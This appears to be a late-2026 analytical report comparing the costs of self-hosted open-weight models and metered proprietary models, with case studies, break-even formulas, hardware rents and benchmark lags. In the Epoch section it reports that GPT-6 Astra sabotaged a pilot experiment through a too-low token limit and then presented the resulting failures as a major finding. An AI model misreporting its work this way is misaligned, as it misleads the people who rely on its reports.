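GLM's code needed many more repairs. Peng and colleagues counted a commit (a saved set of changes) as a repair if its message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug". By this measure, repairs made up 113 of 246 commits with Claude (45.9%) and 275 of 367 with GLM (74.9%). The gap appeared in changes of every size. Among the largest, 15.1% of commits were repairs with Claude and 46.5% with GLM. The longest unbroken run of repairs was 18 commits with Claude and 58 with GLM.

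Most of GLM's repairs (196) fixed faulty logic, compared with 61 for Claude. Another 29 fixed how the code used libraries or other parts of the system, compared with 3 for Claude, and 20 fixed syntax or data types, compared with 2. In one case, GLM wrote code to contact a service inside the company's network but left on a default setting that sent the traffic through an external proxy. The mistake showed up only when the program ran.

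Claude's period had more test repairs than GLM's, 47 compared with 30. Much of this work was maintenance of the testing system rather than correction of the model's work. Excluding test repairs, the shares are 27% for Claude and 67% for GLM, so the main figures probably understate the difference.

Even so, repairs cost little in this calculation compared with the Claude bill. The shared tray would stop being cheaper only if each repair took about 56 minutes instead of 15. Peng and colleagues think the effect on the engineer's working day was the greater burden. The typical time between the first and last commit of a day rose from 6.6 hours to 12.4, although agents often ran unattended for part of that time.

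They also estimated the effect of dividing the engineer's work between the two models. Compared with using Claude for everything, sending only the largest changes to Claude would save 26%, and using GLM for everything would save 35%. No division of the work brought the repair rate down to Claude's.

The study followed a single engineer, who knew what it was testing and used the models in a fixed order. GLM came second, so practice should have helped, but by then the codebase was larger and possibly harder to work on. GLM's best week, with 63.8% repairs, was still worse than Claude's worst, with 55.4%, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the gap. It is less clear how much of the gap came from the model, because Anthropic designs Claude Code and Claude to work together, while Opencode has to work with many models, and Peng and colleagues didn't test GLM without the 4-bit compression.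 The results apply to the two complete set-ups, and GLM might do better in a different one.

### The same comparison at later prices

Most of the Claude bill was for cached text, which is now much cheaper. The same tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $3,990 at November prices. Adding the same repairs brings the total to about $4,980, so the shared tray at $5,859 would be 18% more expensive instead of 40% cheaper. At least seven engineers would now have to share the tray for it to cost less than Claude, even at the previous summer's rent.

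Rents have risen too, by some measures steeply. At $9.52 per chip-hour, the shared tray's total would be about $9,390. If a newer open-weight model needed no more repairs than Claude, the total at the old rent would fall to about $4,440, and self-hosting would be cheaper again.

The original saving also depended on the Claude agents processing 17 times as many tokens as the GLM agents. If the Claude agents had processed only 906 million tokens, as the GLM agents did, their bill would have been about $1,280, half the charge for the shared tray. The Claude agents processed more tokens partly because their histories were very long.

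The study leaves out the option of paying for GLM-5.2 by the token. At the July metered price, the GLM agents' tokens would have cost about $300 for the 28 days if cached text cost a tenth as much as ordinary input, or about $1,280 with no caching discount. Pegatron's shared tray cost $3,453, including operations. For a single engineer, the savings over Claude came from using open weights, not from owning the hardware.

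The extra money let Pegatron keep its source code on its own network, which a metered service can't offer. A company barred by law or contract from sending its code elsewhere may have no metered alternative to compare with.

### Why other estimates differ

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, worked out how long a buyer would take to recover the price of the hardware:

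**months to break even = hardware price ÷ (monthly metered bill − monthly electricity bill)**

The metered bill is what a proprietary supplier would charge for as many tokens as the buyer's machine can produce in working hours. For Kimi K2, Pan and colleagues assumed sixteen Nvidia A100 chips, which cost $240,000 in total and produce 507 million tokens a month. That many tokens would cost about $3,600 from GPT-5 and $27,900 from Claude 4 Opus, so the hardware would pay for itself in 69 months compared with GPT-5 and in just under nine months compared with Claude 4 Opus. At the other extreme, a 32-billion-parameter model on a $2,000 graphics card would break even with Claude 4 Opus in about nine days.

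These figures hold only if the machine runs at full speed throughout the working day and the buyer has a use for every token. The 69 months would rise to about 19 years at 30% utilisation and fall to about 17 months if agents kept the machine fully loaded day and night.

Prices matter as much. Replacing Claude 4 Opus with Claude Opus 5.5 in the calculation lengthens the break-even time from nine months to 33. Pan and colleagues also leave out staff and maintenance costs, and they assume two output tokens for every input token, although agents read far more than they write. Their method helps show which assumptions matter, but the published break-even times are a poor guide for anyone running agents in late 2026.

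Running a model on one's own hardware can be much cheaper when the workload is very large. Airbnb's customer-support assistant handles millions of conversations a month with two open-weight Qwen3 models, a larger one that chooses the actions and a smaller one that writes the replies. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that running the models would cost roughly $6 million a year through a proprietary supplier and $200,000 on the company's own hardware.

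The lower figure covers hardware and electricity at the utilisation that Airbnb measured. It leaves out engineers, on-call staff, model development and shared systems. Zhao and colleagues say that labour costs would not eliminate the saving. This is probably right, since adding $2 million a year for all the omitted costs would still make self-hosting less than half the price, but the saving would no longer be tenfold, let alone thirtyfold. They describe both figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and claim only a more than tenfold cut in the cost of serving the model.

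The $6 million also depends on which proprietary model it assumes, and the paper doesn't name one. The paper reports on the order of ten million turns a year, with up to three calls to the larger model per turn and about 8,000 input and 200 output tokens per call. At three calls per turn and without caching, ten million turns would cost about $1.1 million on Claude Opus 5.5 at late-2026 metered prices and about $80,000 on MiniMax M3 at mid-2026 metered prices. These figures exclude the smaller model, and the real number of turns could be several times higher. Still, a hosted open-weight model might have cost about as little as Airbnb's own hardware. Airbnb had other reasons to self-host, including the freedom to train the models on its own policies and tune them for speed.

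| Estimate | Metered alternative | Load on the hardware | Labour counted | Result for self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, shared | Claude Opus 4.7/4.8 | One engineer pays for 160 of 672 hours | Repairs and operations | 40% cheaper |
| Peng and colleagues, reserved | Claude Opus 4.7/4.8 | One engineer pays for every hour | Repairs and operations | 44% dearer |
| Casoria and colleagues | Proprietary model at $3 and $15 | 1,000 security alerts a day | Analysts' time | Hardware outweighs the savings |
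| Pan and colleagues | Proprietary models of 2025 | Full speed in working hours | None | Pays back in 0.3 to 69 months |
| Zhao and colleagues | Unnamed proprietary model | Millions of conversations a month | None | About 97% cheaper |

The estimates differ mostly because of how busy the hardware is and how expensive the alternative is. All of them compare self-hosting with a proprietary model, which makes self-hosting look better than it would against the same open-weight model at a metered price.

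### What the hardware costs

The table shows the cheapest way to rent enough memory for three sizes of model, with the weights in a 4-bit format.

| | Chips and memory | Example of a model that fits | Rent per hour | Rent for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop machine | One GB10, 119 GB | gpt-oss-120B (120 billion parameters) | $0.24–$0.37 | $160–$250 |
| One server | Four B200s, about 750 GB | GLM-5.2 (753 billion) | $27–$38 | $18,300–$25,600 |
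| Small cluster | Twelve B200s, about 2,250 GB | Kimi K3 (nearly 3 trillion) | $81–$114 | $54,800–$76,800 |

The desktop rents come from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* and are dated 14 November. The lower B200 rents are based on a September quote of $6.79 per chip-hour from the cloud company RunPod, as reported by IntuitionLabs. The higher ones are based on the late-November price of $9.52.

Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than eight B200s can hold, so the table is based on three trays of four. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, and eight could hold the model with memory left over. At the 28 November price of $10.85 an hour each, eight B300s would cost about $87 an hour.

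Memory is far cheaper on small machines. A gigabyte costs about 0.2 to 0.3 cents an hour on a GB10, 3.4 cents on an H100 at the October transaction price, and 3.6 to 5.1 cents on a B200. But the GB10's memory is much slower, so reading the weights for each token takes longer. Mixture-of-experts models suit such machines fairly well, because they need plenty of memory but read only a small part of it for each token.

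Buying hardware is cheaper than renting it for someone who can use it for long enough. In September, IntuitionLabs put the price of a server with eight top-end chips at up to $500,000. If those chips are B200s, renting them for nine to thirteen months would cost the same, not counting the owner's electricity and staff. A full rack of 72 GB300 chips cost between $3 million and $6.5 million, depending on how one measures the price. The rack could hold about thirteen copies of Kimi K3, so buying one makes sense for a hosting company but for few others.

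A buyer also takes the risk that rents will fall. According to SemiAnalysis data cited by IntuitionLabs, the rent for an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. If a company bought H100s in late 2023, its competitors could rent the same chips in February 2026 for less than half the late-2023 rent.

Evidence on the GPU rental market was mixed in late 2026. According to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the spot rent of a B200 was 28% higher in November than in May, while the price of a two-year contract had risen only 14%. Yet The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300, from $15.50 an hour to about $11.

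Published rental prices are also measured in different ways. For the H100 in mid-October, EconoTimes reported a median advertised price of $3.53, compared with the $2.74 that customers of specialist clouds were paying. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from large clouds, specialists and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contracts. A user who can sign a long contract or accept a less established supplier may pay much less than the published price.

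An hour of agent work with prompts averaging 80,000 tokens costs about $0.87 on GLM-5.2 at the metered price. Renting four B200s at $27 to $38 an hour therefore breaks even only with 32 to 44 such agents running continuously. The GPUs should be fast enough, since 44 agents would write about 370 tokens per second in total, only twice what Pegatron's tray produced for one engineer. However, they might not have enough memory to hold all the agents' histories.

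Owning the server lowers the break-even point to thirteen agents, as long as someone else has a use for four of its eight chips. If the server's $500,000 price is spread over three years, the other four chips cost about $10.70 an hour, including electricity and cooling at Pegatron's rates.

The break-even point is higher for the largest models. The same hour of agent work costs about $1.35 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, so if that model needs as much memory as K3, renting eight B300s would break even at 65 agents. Desktop machines break even with far fewer agents. Two GB10s, which together rent for $0.48 to $0.75 an hour, can hold MiniMax M2.5, and Wildpines runs that model on two local units. Metered access to MiniMax M3 costs about $0.19 for the same hour, so the two GB10s would break even at three or four agents, if the machines are fast enough to serve that many.

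## How much of the saving survives mistakes and human checking?

Cheap agent work saves money only if enough of the results are usable. When a program can check them, an open-weight model can fail more often than a proprietary one and still cost less. But if a person has to check them, the checking time often costs more than the tokens, so the model that fails less often tends to be cheaper overall. In 2026, the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best proprietary ones had three to ten months earlier, depending on the test. This lag matters little on short tasks but may matter a lot on long ones.

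### Cost per accepted result

Suppose an attempt at a task costs c dollars in computing and v dollars to check, and succeeds with probability p. If the deployer discards each failure and tries again, one success takes 1/p attempts on average. So:

**cost per accepted result = (c + v) ÷ p**

The formula assumes that the check is always right and that attempts are independent, so a failed attempt at a task doesn't make the next one less likely to succeed.

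In a hypothetical case, a cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while an expensive one costs $13 per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Cheap agent, per accepted result | Expensive agent, per accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.50 | $18.57 |
| $5 | $15.00 | $25.71 |
| $15 | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| $30 | $77.50 | $61.43 |

The cheap agent costs less overall until checking reaches $15 an attempt. That pays for about 26 minutes of a developer's time at the $35 an hour assumed in the Pegatron study, or seven and a half minutes at $120 an hour.

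If the cheap agent were free, the break-even point would rise only to $17.33. If the expensive agent's price fell by half, it would drop to $6.33. Price cuts on proprietary models can therefore reduce the saving far more than price cuts on open-weight models can increase it. Success rates matter even more. If the cheap agent succeeded 65% of the time instead of 40%, it would stay cheaper until checking cost $155 an attempt.

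Success rates are that close on some real work. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran 17 models on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 runs for $75, or $1.29 per solved run. Claude Opus 5 also solved 58, for $120, and Fable 5 solved 57 for $146. The open-weight Kimi K3 solved 90% of its runs, the same share as Fable 5. If a K3 run cost half as much as a Fable 5.1 run, K3 would be cheaper per accepted result as long as checking cost less than about $33 a run.

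Assuming that attempts are independent makes weak agents look better than they are, because some problems can't be solved by retrying. In the study by Bai and colleagues, there were 100 problems that every model failed. The deployer still pays for every attempt at such problems.

People often repair a bad result, as the Pegatron engineer did, instead of running the agent again. If a repair costs r, the average cost of a result is c + v + (1 − p)r. Each result is then checked once, whichever agent produced it, so the cost of checking doesn't affect which agent is cheaper. In the invented case, the cheap agent costs less per result as long as a repair costs less than $40.

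### Errors that the check misses

Checks also let mistakes through. Let m be the chance that the check passes a bad result, and L the damage that a bad result does once someone relies on it. Counting only the correct results:

**cost per correct result = (c + v + (1 − p) × m × L) ÷ p**

If the check in the invented case misses one bad result in ten and each miss costs $100, misses add an average of $6 to each attempt by the cheap agent and $3 to each attempt by the expensive one. The cheap agent then loses its advantage when checking costs $5 an attempt, instead of $15. If each miss costs more than $150, the expensive agent works out cheaper even when checking is free.

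Accepted work from the cheaper, weaker agent is also less reliable under the same check, because more of its work is wrong to begin with. About 13% of its accepted results would be bad, compared with 4% of the expensive agent's.

### Machine checks and human judgement

A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before. It costs almost nothing to run and catches almost every error, provided that someone has stated the theorem correctly. Work that a proof checker can verify is the best case for a cheap model, because the model can fail dozens of times without taking up anyone's time.

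Software tests are nearly as cheap but miss more, since they cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

Much paid work has no automatic check. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (the newsletter Import AI, 2026). Fable 5 scored the 16.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

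With Fable 5's acceptance rate of 16.1%, a client would have to check about six results for each acceptable one. With Opus 4.8's rate of 8.3%, it would be about twelve. If each check costs $20, checking comes to $124 per accepted project with Fable 5 and $241 with Opus 4.8. Even if Opus 4.8 were free to run, it would be cheaper overall only if Fable 5's computing cost more than about $19 per attempt. These figures are averages over all projects, and a client whose project is beyond the agent's ability would never get an acceptable result.

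In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if it had come from an employee. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean p = 0.65 in the formula, since the chance of an acceptable result was close to zero. The saving depends on how long a person takes to find and fix the remaining 35%.

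Some of the faults would be hard to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up might well believe it. But Fable 5.1 usually drew a basic chart correctly on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

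Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of capability. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models preferred their own output to better work by people, which may make it harder to save money by having a model do the checking.

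Low prices helped little on another set of difficult tasks. In November, SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with only 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also compares scores with costs. An OpenAI model gave the best score for the money at almost every level of spending. The exception was the lowest level, where DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, from a Chinese maker of open-weight models, narrowly made the list of best-value models.

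### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in time, by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the date when a proprietary model first reached it.

| What the measure covers | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
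| Time horizons | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the shortest lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

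Epoch AI puts the average gap on its index at 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points. The time-horizon figure comes from Mozilla, and the cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

Results differ most between public and private benchmarks. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark, so they can train on them by accident or tune a model to score well. If makers of open-weight models do this more than others, public scores will make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Private benchmarks may make them look further behind than they are. Some testers keep their questions secret by running the models on other hosts instead of sending the questions to the Chinese companies that make them,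 and a host with a faulty set-up can lower a model's score.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. An average over many months smooths this out, but Raschka's figure is for a single day, less than a month after a strong release.

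Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that averages across skills can also mislead. In February, he put the gap at about six months and expected open-weight models to stay closest in coding, where there is plenty of public training data and programs can check the answers. Results collected by Mozilla fit this. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work, however, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

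Mozilla also reports that, when tested on finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. Always-on agents build up long histories, so this weakness may affect them more than a general index suggests.

Whether the gap is shrinking depends on the measure. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one index to predict the day the gap would close, although the average gap over 18 benchmarks was steady at just under five months. Raschka published his figure of 93 days on the predicted date. No single set of tests works over several years, because models eventually score near the top of each one, so SemiAnalysis used different benchmarks for each period and set the best result in each to 100.

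For someone choosing a model, the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work, and the public ones to routine coding.

### Why a lag matters more on longer tasks

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla estimates that the horizons of the best proprietary models double every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the stronger model's horizon is 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as the weaker model's.

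The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 that turns this ratio into success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's length of work, like the amount of a radioactive substance after each half-life. For a task of length t and an agent with horizon h:

**p = 0.5^(t/h)**

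If the stronger model completes a task half the time, the weaker one completes it about 30% of the time (0.5^1.74). With the lags of eight to ten months found on private benchmarks, it would succeed only 9% to 15% of the time.

| Task length, relative to the stronger model's horizon | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds | Weaker model's attempts for each one by the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
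| A quarter | 84% | 74% | 1.1 |
| Half | 71% | 55% | 1.3 |
| Equal | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| Twice | 25% | 9% | 2.8 |
| Four times | 6% | 0.8% | 7.8 |

An hour of work costs about 2.6 times as much on Fable 5.2 as on Kimi K3.1 Pro when prompts average 80,000 tokens. Kimi would be cheaper on tasks up to nearly twice as long as Fable's horizon if the 1.74 ratio applied to these two models, both used the same number of tokens per attempt, and checking were free. Any cost of checking would lower that limit.

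The failure rate may not be constant, though. An agent that runs tests can notice a mistake and correct it, so one error needn't ruin the task. But as its history grows, an agent can lose its instructions, which would make failure more likely. Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty, so the long tasks an agent completes are likely to be the easier ones.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, the research organisation that produces the best-known time horizons, describes fitting a logistic curve instead of assuming a constant failure rate. This S-shaped curve falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. In a simple version, with task length on a logarithmic scale, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the model's horizon. The weaker model would then complete 36% of the tasks at the stronger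 one's horizon, not far from Ord's 30%. On tasks four times as long, it would need 1.6 times as many attempts as the stronger model, compared with 7.8 under a constant failure rate. The two curves nearly agree at task lengths with plenty of data, but they differ most on the long tasks that always-on agents are supposed to take over.

Splitting a long task into parts helps the weaker model under either curve, if a machine can check each part. Under a constant failure rate, the weaker model needs an average of 3.3 full-length attempts to complete a task as long as the stronger model's horizon, and the stronger model needs two. Splitting the task into four equal parts reduces the work to the equivalent of 1.35 full-length attempts for the weaker model and 1.19 for the stronger. But someone has to divide the work and make sure the parts fit together, and a person checking the results has to do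 four checks instead of one.

### Do longer tasks cost more per hour of human work?

Agents complete longer tasks partly by using more tokens. If their costs rise faster than task length, the newest agents will become more expensive relative to the people they might replace.

Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this was happening. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. His data came from a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grew with its budget per task.

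Every model on the chart had what Ord calls a sweet spot, the budget at which it did an hour's worth of human work most cheaply. The hourly cost there ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Beyond the sweet spot, the hourly cost rose. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

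Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and Ord concluded that there was "moderate evidence" of an exponential rise. He cautioned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the costs of the OpenAI models from the prices of an older one, o1.

A reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. On tasks near each model's horizon, the computing cost of a successful run by a recent model was typically about 3% of the cost of a person doing the same task, with no upward trend. Limiting the budget for each task to 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed progress, and horizons still doubled about every three months.

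The disagreement is about what the budget on METR's chart pays for. An agent's horizon depends partly on its successes on much longer tasks, so the budget has to cover those too. Ord divided that budget by the shorter horizon to get an hourly cost. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 for a horizon in that range. By the reply's estimate, this kind of calculation overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

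The reply has stronger evidence on what a typical success costs. Counting only successes could hide expensive failures, but including failures raised the figures mainly for o1, o1-preview and o3. The costs are rough because METR's records don't separate input from output tokens, which is more likely to affect the level than the trend. Both analyses leave out the cost of checking and use software tasks that people can define clearly.

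If the reply is right, a cheaper model saves less money. An engineer at $120 an hour would cost $960 for an eight-hour task, and a model at 3% of that would cost about $29. A model that did the task for a tenth as much would save about $26, but that saving would be gone if the engineer spent 13 more minutes checking or repairing its work.

### When to combine cheap and expensive models

Routing means sending easy work to a cheap model and hard work to a strong one. The simplest method is to try the cheap model first and call the strong one only if the result fails the check. If the strong model could also have done everything that the cheap one can, this pays when:

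**c₁ + v < p₁ × (c₂ + v)**

The left side is the cost of trying the cheap model on every task, and the right side is the saving on the tasks that no longer need the strong model. In the earlier invented example, the average cost per task falls from $13 to $8.80 if checking is free. The saving disappears once checking costs $7 an attempt, because a person has to inspect 60% of the tasks twice.

Choosing the model in advance avoids the wasted first attempts, but it requires knowing which tasks are hard. Bai and colleagues found that even token use is hard to predict. A rule of thumb may still work when the same kinds of task recur. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks and considers it no better than Opus 5.5 for most others. Kan and colleagues think Fable already isn't worth its price for many tasks.

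Lambert sees a large unmet demand for small, specialised open-weight models that could handle an agent's repetitive sub-tasks at a small fraction of the cost. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that open-weight models would take a growing share of this work. But the Pegatron study found that routing doesn't always recover the strong model's quality.

Switching models in the middle of a task can cost more than it saves. In the hour with 80,000-token prompts, a typical step on Fable 5.2 costs about 7 cents, because most of the prompt is already cached. Moving that step to Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about 17 cents, because Kimi would have to read the whole history at full price. The strong model can avoid this by giving the cheaper one a complete sub-task and a short brief. Having Kimi read a 5,000-token brief costs one cent. *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra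 Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which Fable directs the work and smaller models carry it out.

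## Why are open-weight models cheap, and how have they changed the market?

Open-weight models are cheap mainly because several companies can sell the same one, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. A company that is the only seller of a proprietary model can charge extra to recover its training and research costs. Makers of open-weight models have those costs too. In August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V4 models were among the cheapest available, more than quadrupled its output prices for peak hours. Two months later, a dozen other hosts were still selling the smaller V4 model's output at about DeepSeek's old price or less. There is less evidence that open-weight releases push proprietary prices down. On the marketplace with the best public data, most spending in 2025 still went to proprietary models.

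### Many sellers of one model

A seller's markup depends on how many customers leave when it raises its price. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales a seller loses when its price rises by 1%. The most profitable price satisfies:

**(price − serving cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity**

Suppose it costs $1 to serve a million tokens. A seller that loses 2% of its sales for each 1% it raises its price makes the most profit by charging $2. If other hosts offer the same weights, it might lose 10% of its sales for the same increase, and its best price is then $1.11. Training costs don't affect the best price because the seller has already spent that money. They matter when a company is deciding whether to train a model, since a company that expects to sell at $1.11 has little reason to spend $100 million on one.

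*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies a version of this formula to models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter. It also compares prices for 43 open-weight models sold by both the maker and at least two other hosts. The maker charged more than the cheapest host 86% of the time, and typically 3.7 times as much. If the cheapest host sells at roughly its serving cost, the typical maker keeps 73% of the price as margin. On the same assumption, the margin was 83% for Alibaba, 66% for Mistral, 19% for Moonshot and 10% for DeepSeek. The price data end in February 2026, before DeepSeek's price increase.

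A company that releases a model's weights can still charge more than the model costs to run. Some customers stay with the maker because they trust it to run the model properly, or because they haven't compared prices. Competition also varies by model. OpenRouter listed 41 hosting companies in December 2024 and 74 in July 2026, but the median model still had only two sellers. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had 29 in October. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 restricts competition further by requiring large hosts to get a separate agreement to sell the model.

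### Why hosts of the same model differ

The cheapest host of an open-weight model may not match the speed or accuracy of other hosts. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared competing hosts of six open-weight models by sending them identical questions. For the same model, prices differed by a factor of up to 8.8 and response times by a factor of up to 68. On multi-step maths problems, scores ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 hosts of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

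Hosts store the weights at different precisions, run them with different software and set different time limits for requests. Buyers can't rely on the advertised precision to predict accuracy, because services that advertised the same precision sometimes differed sharply in accuracy.

More expensive hosts tended to be faster in all 21 of the larger comparisons, but price had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05) and none with availability. The cheapest host's accuracy was more than five percentage points below the best host's in 5 of 18 smaller comparisons, and the most expensive host's was in 3. A buyer who tested the hosts and chose the cheapest reliable one within five points of the best would typically have paid half as much as at the most expensive host.

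Some of the spread in accuracy is probably chance, because the smaller tests had only 100 to 150 questions each, too few to tell many hosts apart. But one host of Llama 3.3 scored close to normal on general knowledge and very poorly on multi-step reasoning. That fault would be easy to miss in a quick trial and would seriously impair an agent, which has to get many steps right in a row.

The results also go out of date. When He and colleagues repeated the tests after 13 days, the best choice of host had changed in 4 of 17 cases, and a month later it had changed again in 2 of 18. Most of these changes came from outages, request limits and hosts leaving the market, as posted prices rarely moved. An always-on agent can tolerate slow hosts, so it can use the cheapest ones, but its deployer has to keep checking that the host is running the model properly. Moving a running agent to another host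 also means paying to process its whole history again at the uncached rate.

### Who pays for the training

Developers have little time to recover the cost of a model. On OpenRouter, a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in the first year, according to Zhang and colleagues. Newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of the lost share. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60% margin, a model needs annualised revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within about a month of launch to recover that cost.

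At DeepSeek's 10% margin, the same formula shows that annualised revenue would have to reach 15 to 19 times the model's cost. For a model that cost $10 million, that is $154 million to $189 million, compared with $26 million to $31 million at a 60% margin. A maker with such thin margins is unlikely to pay for training out of token sales alone.

Open-weight models are cheap partly because they cost less to train. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.4 million to train and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $340 million. By Du's figures, DeepSeek paid nearly twice as much per unit of computation but used less than a hundredth as much computation. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, leaving out salaries and failed experiments, so the gap between the two companies' budgets may be smaller.

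The rest of the money comes from investors or from a company's other businesses. In August 2026, DeepSeek was raising a large round of funding and had begun preparing to sell shares to the public (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, also earns money by hosting models, including DeepSeek's. Moonshot can charge other hosts for the right to sell K3. Investors may accept prices below the full cost for years, but they eventually want a return, so the maker of an open-weight model may not be able to keep offering today's price.

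### DeepSeek's price rise

DeepSeek released V4 Flash and the larger V4 Pro in April 2026. Output tokens cost $0.28 per million on Flash and $3.48 on Pro, according to Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API pricing*. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) records that the company permanently cut Pro's prices by 75% on 22 May. DeepSeek also warned on its price page that it would soon charge double during Beijing business hours, but it gave no date.

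On 13 August it announced new prices that raised the ordinary rate as well. They took effect at midnight on 17 August, Beijing time.

| Price per million tokens | Before | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, output | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4 Pro, output | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |
| V4 Pro, new input | $0.44* | $0.66* | $1.32* |
| V4 Pro, cached input | $0.0036 | $0.022 | $0.044 |

*An asterisk marks an estimate. The old input price is the April price less 75%, and the new ones are converted from yuan at the rate implied by the output prices.*

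The output prices come from Rai and the yuan prices from TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026). APIYI, which resells access to models, points out that the price of cached input on Pro rose the most, by about twelve times at peak.

The peak rate applies from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, which in August was 9 p.m. to midnight and 2 to 6 a.m. in New York. An American office that used the model only during the day would never have paid the peak rate, but one that left agents running overnight would have paid it for seven hours.

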